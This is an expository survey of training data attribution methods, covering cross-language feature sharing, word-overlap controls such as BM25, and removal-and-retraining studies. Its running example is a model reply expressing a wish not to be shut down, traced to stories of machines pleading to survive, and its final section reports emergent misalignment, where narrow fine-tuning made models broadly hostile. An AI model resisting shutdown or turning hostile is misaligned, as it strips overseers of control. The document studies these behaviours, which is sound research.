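Transfer between languages may occur because models use some of the same features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) in different languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages. According to Anthropic's summary, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active across languages. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Feature sharing between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence across languages rises with model size.

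Later work found a similar arrangement in open models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons tracking the concept were in the early and middle layers, while those tracking the language were spread throughout the network, with many in the final layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that strengthening existing internal features could correct some of a model's wrong answers, so those features affected the output.

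How much sharing between languages a study finds depends on what it compares. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), mostly the same components were active for all languages, but the signals passing through them in Gemma-2 2B clustered by language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs? Everywhere* (2026) reports that language-specific features are represented throughout the models.

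Shared features make influence across languages possible, because changing a weight that both languages use can affect both, but they don't guarantee it, because gradient scores also depend on the errors. Suppose a position in an English passage and one in a Korean reply have an input similarity of 0.8 because the model represents their meaning similarly. The pair's contribution to the score is this number multiplied by the similarity of their errors. If the error similarity is 0.5, the pair contributes 0.4. If the errors are unrelated, it contributes nothing. If the error similarity is −0.2, it contributes −0.16, which means the pair's effect is to make the Korean reply less likely.

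In one case reported by Liu and colleagues, shared representations weren't enough for the model to answer correctly. During training, its representations of questions about rare facts in English and in the other language became more similar, both for facts it got right and for facts it got wrong. The increase was larger for the facts it got right, but accuracy on the others didn't improve.

A model can also learn a shared concept's associations separately from each language. It might have one concept of being shut down and still learn from Korean stories how Korean-speaking characters respond to it. Researchers couldn't determine which language's texts the model learned the response from just by finding that concept inside the model, so the translated-query test is more direct evidence, despite its small size. Scoring the translated queries one layer at a time would connect the two kinds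 of evidence. If shared concepts are the right explanation, most of the influence of English passages should be in the middle layers.

### Traits in other languages

*Personality Vector* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about traits. It took the weight changes from fine-tuning a model on English dialogues that express a personality and added them to a Korean and a Chinese language model. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction. The phrase account doesn't easily explain this, because the fine-tuning dialogues contained only English phrases. But adding weight changes to another model is different from training one model in English and then talking to it in Korean, and a broad personality trait may transfer more easily than a response to a particular situation.

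Safety behaviour seems to transfer less reliably. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) studied groups of interacting models in 16 languages and concluded that safety demonstrated in English doesn't carry over to other languages. This result doesn't measure how much the models learned from English. A model could learn a disposition from English text and still behave differently in Thai because of Thai training data, or because it understands Thai less well.

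Researchers have also compared concept vectors across languages. These vectors are directions in a model's internal activations that track a trait or concept. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's default assistant persona from other roles it can play. They did this separately in 31 languages and measured each direction's cosine similarity with the English one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743.

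Noise accounts for little of the difference. Two separate extractions had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, and correcting for this raises the similarity between the Swahili and English personas only to about 0.41. That is still far above the roughly zero similarity expected between two random directions in such a large space, so the persona seems to be partly shared. It was more similar to the English one in languages with more text on the web, also in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

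The exact figures depend on how the persona is extracted. For the languages with the least web text, the main method gave an average similarity of 0.577, while a different method gave 0.713. Yoo and colleagues also used a language model to translate the prompts, without human checks, so poor translations could make low-resource languages look more different than they are.

Other concept vectors also transfer unevenly between languages. In the studies that Yoo and colleagues review, refusal directions were roughly parallel across 14 languages, but an English refusal signal was only weakly preserved in four African languages. Vectors for an "evil" persona transferred better from languages with a lot of data to languages with little. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), combining vectors for positive and negative sentiment from several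 languages helped Gemma-3 in languages such as Hausa and Sundanese, but reduced Qwen-3's performance by more than 5 percent.

Chinese was an exception in Yoo and colleagues' main results. Although it has a large share of the web, its assistant direction had a similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona of Qwen, whose developer is Chinese, may include a rule-following component that the English one lacks, since Qwen3 models decline or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They couldn't check this without the training data. If they are right, a scan of English text could find the source of most of the assistant's character but miss that of a trait that appears only in Chinese.

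## Tests that separate shared words from shared meaning

Translating a query removes nearly all the words it shares with a training passage, but the model may also process the translation less well. Several other controls work within a single language.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents of similar length and word frequency | The theme is simply common, or the method favours long documents or rare words | Words shared with the query |
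| Documents with similar BM25 scores | Shared words in any order | Shared phrases, grammar and format |
| Paraphrased queries | Dependence on the exact wording | Names and other words that survive paraphrasing |
| Invented words | Knowledge from other documents | The invented word itself, if both texts contain it |
| Renamed words | Matches on the original names | The remaining words and the format |
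| Subtracting the score for a near-identical wrong answer | Whatever the two answers share | The words that differ |
| Statistical adjustment for overlap | Differences in measured overlap | Overlap that the measure misses |

### Documents that share as many words

Suppose researchers read the 100 top-attributed documents for a reply about shutdown and find that 60 are about survival. (The numbers here are invented.) In 100 random documents of similar length and word frequency, only 2 are about survival. The difference shows that the method finds relevant documents, but BM25 can do that too.

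For a fairer comparison, the researchers match each top document with one outside the top 100 that has nearly the same BM25 score for the query. Of these 100 word-matched documents, 45 are about survival, so the excess that word matching can't explain is 15, not 58. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 14, so the true excess could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 30. A convincing result would need longer lists or several queries.

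The number of documents that influence the model through their meaning may also be higher or lower than 15. Some of the other 45 may do so too and just happen to contain the right words. Some of the 15 could instead be phrase matches that BM25 missed, because it ignores word order and treats the phrase "continue existing" like the same two words in separate paragraphs. Matching on the longest shared phrase would help exclude these.

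A simpler option is to compare the top-attributed documents with those that have the highest BM25 scores, a measure of word overlap with the query. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* does this and also uses a random comparison group matched on length and word frequency. The highest-scoring BM25 documents overlap with the query at least as much as the top-attributed ones by that measure. If the top-attributed documents are still more often on the theme, word matching is an unlikely explanation.

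### Blind rating

An excess of 15 is small enough that the raters' expectations could have produced it. A story about a patient recovering from surgery might or might not count as being about survival. If raters know which documents the attribution method chose and accept 10 borderline ones that they would otherwise reject, an excess of 5 becomes 15.

To prevent this, researchers can write down a definition of the theme in advance, shuffle all 300 documents and hide which group each came from. It's probably best to hide the query too, since a shared phrase can make an unrelated document look relevant. Having a second person rate the same documents would show how many are borderline. Blinding stops the raters' errors from favouring one group, but it can't show that the theme caused the influence, because the documents might also share a tone or a format.

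### Paraphrased queries

In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested how paraphrasing affects BM25. They ran 100 queries from Akyürek and colleagues' fact-tracing benchmark against 10,000 training examples, then repeated the search with automatically paraphrased queries. Precision is the share of retrieved examples that state the fact, and recall is the share of all such examples that the search retrieved.

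| BM25 result | Original queries | Paraphrased queries |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Precision, top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Precision, top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Recall, top 25 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

BM25 lost only about a quarter of its precision when the questions were paraphrased, presumably because a question about Maryland still has to mention Maryland. So an attribution method that still works after paraphrasing isn't necessarily using meaning. For the test to suggest that it is, the method would need to lose clearly less precision than BM25.

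*Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports a more demanding test. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite a training document to different degrees, used each version as a query, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 documents. They compared an influence function and BM25 with their own method, which adds up gradient products over the training run.

| Query | Their method | Influence function | BM25 |
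|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical to the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 2 |
| New text on a similar topic | 146 | 292 | 20,917 |

BM25 did best on the heavy paraphrases, so even those must have kept some distinctive words. Only the last row tests shared meaning separately from shared words. In the printed example, the original is a Wikipedia passage about a musician recruiting a new line-up for a band, and the query is a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The influence function ranked originals of this kind in the top 0.1 percent on average, while BM25 ranked them in the top 7 percent.

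This is good evidence of influence with little word overlap, and it comes from GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than any that Grosse and colleagues scanned. The result fits the suggestion that abstract influence exists in small models but ranks below phrase matches. Someone who read only the top 20 passages would miss a document ranked 292nd.

The test has no control to check whether the band passage also ranks highly for a story about a baker. If it does, the passage's style or general usefulness as training text would explain the result better than its topic.

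### Invented and renamed words

Invented words ensure that a model couldn't have learned a fact elsewhere, but they don't remove word overlap. This is why BM25 did so well on the invented functions in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues.

On the same benchmark, the gradient method TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each function had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had 50. It found almost none when the training data also contained the distractors. Such distractors are a useful control because they share the query's format but not the queried fact.

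Renaming words removes overlap more directly, as Grosse and colleagues did when they changed a program's variable names to A, B and C. For the shutdown reply, a researcher could replace "shut down" in an influential passage with an invented verb that the passage defines. If the passage kept its influence, the original phrase couldn't have been the main cause. However, an invented verb also makes the text harder to predict, which changes the gradient. Making the same replacement in an unrelated passage would show how much this effect alone changes a passage's influence.

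### Subtracting a near-identical answer

Another approach is to score each passage for two answers that differ in only one respect and subtract one score from the other. Take the replies "I do not want to be shut down" and "I do not mind being shut down", with these invented scores:

| Passage | "do not want" | "do not mind" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council shuts down a mill | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
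| A robot begs its crew to let it live | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The council passage ranks first for the original reply, but the robot passage has the larger difference. Subtraction removes the influence of the shared topic and most of the shared wording. The remaining influence could still come from the words that differ, so a passage that contains "want" many times might also have a large difference.

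Sindlinger and colleagues ran into this problem with "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". After subtraction, all of BM25's top ten sentences had the target reflexive construction, compared with at most 30 percent for the gradient methods. The two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so BM25 was in effect searching for "himself", which is nearly enough to identify the construction. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best gradient method reached 86 percent and beat BM25.

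Sindlinger and colleagues got fairly similar rankings with and without subtraction for three kinds of query, including facts. But for reflexives and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, the correct sentence's score alone wasn't enough to find the relevant training data. An ordinary list of top passages can therefore miss the property a researcher cares about, even when the model learned it from identifiable examples.

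### Statistical adjustment

Sometimes there are too few word-matched documents for a good comparison group. Researchers can then compare documents with similar overlap within the data they have. Suppose 100 documents are on the theme and 100 aren't, with these invented average influence scores:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| On the theme | 0.06 (80 documents) | 0.02 (20 documents) |
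| Off the theme | 0.05 (20 documents) | 0.01 (80 documents) |

The overall averages are 0.052 for documents on the theme and 0.018 for the others, so the theme seems to add 0.034. Among documents with similar word overlap, it adds only 0.01. Most of the apparent effect arises because documents on the theme tend to share more words with the query.

A regression makes the same adjustment with finer measures of overlap and can also adjust for length and format. But it can only adjust for what is measured, so if the overlap measures miss shared phrases, the estimated effect of the theme will include some of the phrases' effect. And if nearly every document on the theme shares many words with the query, the estimate will depend on a few unusual documents.

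### Training examples with almost no overlap

The most direct test is to remove training examples that share almost no words with the query and see whether the model's answer changes. Yeh and colleagues did this with a small BERT model that classifies comments as toxic or not. For each of 40 test comments, they selected the 5,000 training comments, out of 50,000, with the least word overlap. They used gradients in the embedding layer to find the most helpful or most harmful of these, removed between 10 and 100 of them, and retrained the model.

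The table gives the average change in the model's score for the correct label. If the method works, removing helpful examples should lower this score and removing harmful ones should raise it.

| Examples considered | Helpful ones removed | Harmful ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| All training comments | −0.100 | +0.149 |
| Least overlap, word embeddings frozen | −0.018 | +0.026 |
| The same, ignoring common tokens in the score | +0.003 | +0.001 |
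| Least overlap, word embeddings trained as usual | +0.002 | −0.003 |

With the embeddings frozen, the low-overlap examples had a small effect, less than a fifth of the effect of examples chosen from all comments. With ordinary training, the effect disappeared, and none of the influence methods the researchers tried could find low-overlap examples that mattered. The claim that embedding gradients can capture influence without shared words therefore depends on freezing the embeddings, which is unusual in training.

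Yeh and colleagues suggest that two words that start with the same embedding can end up with different ones if the embeddings are free to change. Freezing the embeddings keeps them identical, so what the model learns about one word also applies to the other.

This is some of the best evidence that shared words matter in themselves, but we can't learn much from it about large language models. The classifier is tiny, and the researchers removed at most 100 examples at a time, so they would have missed a weak effect spread over thousands of comments.

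Yeh and colleagues also tested a score that replaced the model's measure of similarity with TF-IDF word overlap. Removing the examples it rated most helpful had about two-thirds of the embedding method's effect for toxic comments and just over half for news topics. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it had almost no effect (−0.004, compared with −0.198 for the embedding method). They point out that a single negation can reverse the correct label in that task. Word overlap can therefore be a strong or useless baseline, depending on the behaviour being studied.

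### Why similar documents aren't evidence of influence

Embedding search, which Gecko uses, compares texts through vectors that represent their meaning and returns the documents closest to the query. For a reply about shutdown, it will return stories about machines and survival if the collection contains any. It would return the same list for any model that gave the same reply, including one never trained on those stories. Because the search selects documents for their similarity in meaning to the reply, a shared theme can't count as evidence of abstract influence.

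Searching with the model's own internal vectors makes the list depend on the model, but the search still measures similarity rather than influence. For example, a story in which a machine calmly accepts being switched off shares a theme with the shutdown reply, but training on that story could make the reply less likely.

Chen and colleagues give an example from a query about the office of Comptroller of Maryland. The search with internal vectors returned sentences about the Mayor of Moscow, an embassy in Cyprus and the town council of Edmonton. These all concern government, but none supports the fact.

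The gradient method failed in a different way. Its second result was a list of American states where something is found, with "Maryland" as the word to predict. It also gave low scores to training examples that contained the right fact but tested it differently, such as by hiding the other name. Some of these low scores could be accurate, because models are poor at learning facts in reverse.

Tools for searching training data have the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that links its outputs to concepts and training data, and suggests retrieving similar training data to diagnose an output. This could be useful for debugging, but similarity wouldn't show that the retrieved text caused the output.

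Finding out whether similar documents influence a model requires a separate test, and the answer can vary. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and on old books. They then ran the tail-patch test on text the models had generated, counting both increases and decreases in the text's probability.

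| Top passage chosen by | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6% | 42.9% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 75.7% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 43.5% | 127.5% |

Passages with shared words had more effect on the factual text, while passages with similar meaning had more effect on the literary text. Researchers could still use embedding search to collect documents that share the query's theme but few of its words, and then compare their influence scores with those of random documents.

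### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, external embedding models and word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65 percent only when a word-overlap method was paired with an embedding method. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

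Gradient scores agree little with BM25, which suggests that they don't mainly measure word overlap. They agree no better with embeddings, so this result isn't evidence that they measure meaning. Much of the disagreement could also be about documents that hardly matter, because most pairs of random documents are unrelated to the query.

The nearest documents may be more informative. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the query whose two lists of five nearest documents overlapped most. On the fact-tracing and coding datasets, the gradient and embedding lists shared four documents, while the gradient and BM25 lists shared one. On the maths dataset, each pair shared two. These are hand-picked best cases, and the researchers don't report concealing from whoever read the lists which method produced each one.

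They also found that gradients sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, though the two share neither a topic nor a meaning. In both, an assistant explains a limit instead of solving a task. The top documents for a refusal could therefore rank highly because they are this kind of reply, rather than because they have anything to do with danger, so a comparison group should include other replies of this kind.

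The paper concludes that methods within a family are partly interchangeable, but methods from different families aren't reliable substitutes. It recommends combining sources of information, because one family may give an incomplete picture, and warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. It also advises against using one family to preselect documents for another, which is what a BM25 filter does for an influence function. The study didn't compare the rankings with the effects of removing data, so it can't show which family is right when they disagree.

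## Retraining without selected sentences

The most direct way to test a ranking is to remove the highly ranked text and retrain the model, but each test requires a full training run. Researchers have therefore done this mainly with small models and for grammar, where simple rules can find most of the sentences that contain a given pattern.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, call examples of a grammatical pattern direct evidence and examples of related patterns indirect evidence. They trained models on text resembling what children hear. Only 0.067 percent of the sentences were direct evidence for the rule that "herself" in "The boy said the girl likes herself" must refer to the girl. Neural models trained on 10 million words, a low estimate of what a child hears by age five, did better than chance on rare patterns like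 this, though children seem to learn most of them from less. A model that learns a pattern from sentences that don't contain it must be using something more general than the pattern's wording.

### Learning a pattern from its relatives

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually goes with a plural noun. They trained models on 100 million words, with and without the 2,448 such phrases they found. A model was counted correct only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four corrupted versions, which guessing would achieve 6.25 percent of the time. Accuracy was about 70 percent with the phrases and 47 percent without them. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0.

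In another version of the text, Misra and Mahowald scrambled each phrase into the order "five beautiful a days". The model trained on this text scored 37 percent on the scrambled pattern and about 43 percent on the correct one, which it had never seen. The rest of the text apparently supported the correct pattern more than thousands of examples supported the scrambled one. Part of that support came from phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single unit. Removing related patterns like this one made the unseen phrases 36.5 percent less likely on average, and the loss of data alone didn't explain the drop.

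Grammatical form may be easier to learn this way than meaning. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested models on sentences such as "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid". The phrase "let alone" appeared fewer than 300 times in the 100 million words of training text, but the models learned three restrictions on its use with accuracies between 88 and 99 percent. They still learned the restrictions when the training text contained neither "let alone" nor similar phrases such as "much less". However, removing every use of the separate words "let" and "alone" eliminated most of this knowledge, so the models' generalisation depended on having seen those words.

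The same models didn't learn what the phrase means. Given "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", they didn't prefer the continuation in which the black pair costs more. They scored 4.9 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 94 percent for the much larger GPT-4.1. Results about grammar may therefore not carry over to traits, which depend more on meaning than on form.

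In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) found much weaker generalisation. They added invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text and tested seven grammatical patterns. For example, the model might see an invented noun in "[noun] judges her work" and then have to prefer "[noun] has devoted herself" to "[noun] has devoted himself". Such evidence rarely helped, and for some patterns the model failed even after up to 100 exposures to sentences that had the same structure and invented word as the test sentence and differed only in the other words.

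The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. Misra and Mahowald's models had already learned the words and had to accept a new arrangement of them. Oba and colleagues' model had to learn a property of a new word, and could do so only from the few sentences containing it. A small model may generalise a common structure well and still learn little about an individual word.

### Finding the indirect evidence

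These studies show that indirect evidence exists, but researchers had to guess which constructions might supply it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses influence functions to search for it instead. It covers 15 grammatical patterns, each tested with pairs of sentences of which only one is correct. The patterns and the rules for detecting them come from an earlier study by Patil and colleagues. For each pair, the researchers calculated the margin $m$ by which the 67-million-parameter model preferred the correct sentence, and a loss based on it:

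$$m=\log p(\text{correct})-\log p(\text{incorrect}),\qquad \ell=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

Pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right have the most effect on this loss. A pair's weight in the gradient is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. The researchers averaged the loss over 307 to 462 pairs per pattern, so each training sentence got one EK-FAC score per pattern. The scores included the attention layers, which the scans by Grosse and colleagues left out.

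The researchers then set aside the direct evidence and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent of the 2.4 million in the training data. They retrained the model from the same starting parameters, with the remaining data in the same order. They did this for five sets of starting parameters, and repeated it with two control groups of the same size, one chosen by BM25 and one chosen at random to match the influential sentences in length and word frequency. The table shows the average accuracy for six of the patterns, on pairs not used in the scoring. Guessing would give 50 percent.

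| Example (correct / incorrect) | Nothing removed | Random removed | BM25 group removed | Influential removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This goose isn't / weren't bothering Edward | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
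| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern and every starting point. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the BM25 group usually had little more effect than removing random sentences. The main exception was questions such as "Should I ever join?", where it lowered accuracy by about 10 points more than random removal did.

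The effect was also fairly specific, so the influential sentences weren't just generally useful training text. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on other patterns.

The largest drops are harder to interpret. A model that had not learned a pattern should score about 50 percent, but after removal the models came to prefer the incorrect sentence on five patterns, scoring only 6.3 percent on one. The selection removes the sentences that most favour the correct answer and leaves those that favour the incorrect one, which could reverse a weak preference even if the model had never learned the rule. The researchers acknowledge that for poorly learned patterns, removal may only shift preferences tied to the sentence templates in the test. The smaller drops for well-learned patterns, such as from 94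 to 86 percent for "that grocery store", are better evidence that the models learned grammar from the removed sentences.

For the five patterns with enough direct evidence, the researchers also removed 60,000 random sentences that contained the pattern. This reduced accuracy less than removing the influential indirect evidence did. The result doesn't show that direct evidence matters less overall, because the direct sentences were chosen at random while the indirect ones were chosen for their influence, and between 13 and 87 percent of the direct evidence stayed in the training data.

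### Shared words and shared structure

The influential sentences overlapped with the test sentences only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much as random sentences did, measured by average BM25 score. The BM25 group overlapped about twice as much as the influential group, but removing it had little effect.

To measure shared structure, the researchers split each detection rule into conditions and counted how many each sentence met. The influential sentences met structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate, across the 11 patterns for which this comparison was informative. The following pair illustrates a partial match:

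- **Test sentence:** "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves."
- **Influential training sentence:** "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

In both sentences, "themselves" agrees with a plural subject, and another noun stands between that subject and the verb. The training sentence lacks the clause beginning with "who", so it doesn't count as direct evidence under the rule. The sentences have different topics but share "themselves", the word being tested.

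This overlap would barely affect the BM25 figures. The researchers compared each training sentence with the combined vocabulary of all the test pairs for a pattern. That vocabulary is full of words like "couch" and "Natalie" that are unrelated to the grammar, so a sentence could share the one word that matters and still score low.

The structural measure has the opposite problem, because some of its conditions require particular words. For the pattern in "Only Bill would ever complain", it requires just the word "only". For another pattern it requires just a negation such as "not", and for a third, just one of "this", "that", "these" or "those". So part of the 4.7-fold difference is a difference in shared function words.

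The results are still strong evidence against the idea that overall word overlap determines influence, but they don't show that the model learned structure independently of words. A better control would be a group of sentences that contain "themselves" or "only" as often as the influential ones do, but in unrelated structures. If removing that group did much less harm than removing the influential sentences, the structure itself would have to matter.

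Some of the sentences classed as indirect evidence are also close to direct evidence. For three patterns, the rules count a construction as direct evidence only when it uses words from the test's own lists. The phrase "those products" counts as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun, because "products" isn't on the list. To learn from it, a model has to generalise to new nouns but not to a new structure. The researchers also didn't check a sample of the influential sentences by hand, so they don't know how much other direct evidence the rules missed.

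### Recovering the removed sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that provided direct evidence, retrained the model, and selected the test items that the full model got right and the retrained model got wrong. Since the removed sentences presumably taught the full model these items, a good attribution method should rank them highly for that model. The experiments used GPT-2-type models with 125 or 356 million parameters, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text.

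The table shows results for the models trained on the most text. The last column gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property, for the best of three gradient methods. The facts come from two models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

| Pattern or facts | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy after removal | Target sentences in top ten |
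|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

These shares are far above chance. For instance, the sentences removed for all the Wikipedia facts together made up 1.2 percent of that text, so ten random sentences would almost never include one about a particular fact. But influence scores did not reliably find the target sentences, and simple word matching sometimes did as well or better. Every sentence BM25 retrieved for reflexives such as "himself" was a target, and it matched the best gradient method for "Which girls ran?".

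As explained earlier, subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" leaves BM25 matching on "himself". This supports the worry about the BM25 group in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. Word matching can be a strong competitor when it focuses on the word that determines whether the sentence is grammatical.

Most of the target sentences that the gradient method K-FAC did find also shared a specific word with the query. In the model trained on the most text, 96 percent of those for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the query. A query with "himself" rarely brought up sentences with "themselves", though both follow the same rule. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, 79 percent contained the same word as the query. The subtraction probably increases these figures, because it focuses the score on the word that differs. Still, the figures don't suggest that the model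 stored one rule for all reflexives.

Sindlinger and colleagues classified most of the other top sentences for grammar, such as those with a negation but no "anymore", as indirectly relevant. This is plausible, but they chose the categories after examining the results and don't report how often random sentences would fit them. Negations are common, so some of these matches could be due to chance.

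Errors in the filters also make the results less certain. In a check of 100 candidate sentences, the filter for "Which girls ran?" caught 62 percent of the true examples, and 62 percent of its selections were correct. Much of the direct evidence for this pattern therefore stayed in the training text. The filter for "There are few cars" caught 78 percent of the true examples. The model trained without the sentences it selected still scored 91.3 percent, perhaps because the filter missed some examples or because indirect evidence is enough for such an easy pattern.

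### Facts that survive removal

The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts. For each one, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. If an entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. The retrained model still got 398 of the 659 facts right.

Some of these facts may have survived because the filter didn't recognise every form of a name. The model could also have guessed from base rates, or from the remaining mentions of frequent entities such as France. Most of the top sentences for these facts named only one of the two entities, which isn't necessarily an error if such sentences can support a correct answer.

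Some of the remaining 261 facts may also have been lost by chance. The retrained model got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, stops it from competing with Prague as an answer for the Czech Republic. But the two models also saw their training text in different orders, and even two runs on identical text would each get some facts right that the other got wrong, in roughly equal numbers. If chance explains most of the 158 gains, it could explain a similar number of the 261 losses. The attribution test would then include many facts whose loss no ranking could correctly trace to the removed sentences. Training each model several times would show which facts depend reliably on the text that names both entities.

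### Why small models seem to contradict the scans

In the 810-million-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the 20 most influential passages for the shutdown reply all shared short phrases with it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* found mostly structural influence in a model less than a tenth of that size. If influence becomes abstract only as models grow, the smaller model should have depended more on shared words.

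Averaging over hundreds of pairs probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a pattern has 400 test pairs, and one of them mentions a couch. A training sentence about a couch scores 4 for that pair and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.01. A sentence whose reflexive agrees with its subject scores 0.1 for every pair, so it ranks above the couch sentence for the pattern as a whole, although the couch sentence ranks first for the single pair. Both sentences in that pair mention the couch, so comparing them further reduces the effect of the shared word. A scan of a single reply includes neither the averaging nor the comparison.

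The results from Sindlinger and colleagues fit this explanation. They used contrasting pairs but ranked sentences for each pair separately, and the target sentences they found mostly repeated the query's word. They also used different models and data, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

The length of the list also matters. A group of 60,000 sentences is one in 40 of the training data, while the top 20 of 10 million passages are one in 500,000. The next table shows how concentrated the direct evidence is at the top of the grammar rankings.

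| Example of the pattern | Top 100 | Top 60,000 | All training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| There aren't many lights darkening | 90.0% | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Those banks had not ever lied | 67.8% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Craig explored that grocery store | 24.8% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Someone who read only the first 100 sentences for "There aren't many lights darkening" would conclude that the model learned the pattern almost entirely from direct examples. For 14 of the 15 patterns, direct evidence also shared more words with the test sentences than indirect evidence. The researchers measured overlap after setting the direct evidence aside, so their low overlap figures don't describe the very top of the ranking, which may well look more like the small model's list in the scans.

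Finally, grammar is a different kind of abstraction from a theme. The test sentences combine random words in fixed templates, so they have no sensible topic and contain few phrases that would occur elsewhere, whereas a conversational reply contains many phrases to match, such as "as long as". Agreement between a subject and a reflexive is common in ordinary text, and a small model can learn it. Recognising that a spaceship's computer and a chatbot are in similar situations probably takes more capacity. Small models could therefore generalise over grammar while still relying on matching phrases in conversation.

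These explanations resolve most of the conflict, but nobody has tested how much each contributes. Researchers could isolate the first two without retraining by re-ranking the same training sentences for one pair at a time and measuring the word overlap of the top 20. The approach could also work for traits such as sycophancy. They could write several hundred questions, each with a flattering and an honest answer, and average the difference in influence between the two answers across all the questions. Phrases that appear in only one answer would then have little effect on the average, whatever the size of the model.

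## Fine-tuning experiments on character traits

Removal tests take much less compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because a fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples. Researchers can remove some of them, retrain the model and measure a trait dozens of times. They have done this mostly for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model broadly hostile or harmful.

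In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and then asked them eight open-ended questions. A judge model rated between 17 and 35 percent of the answers as misaligned. For models trained on good advice from the same domains instead, the share never exceeded 0.5 percent.

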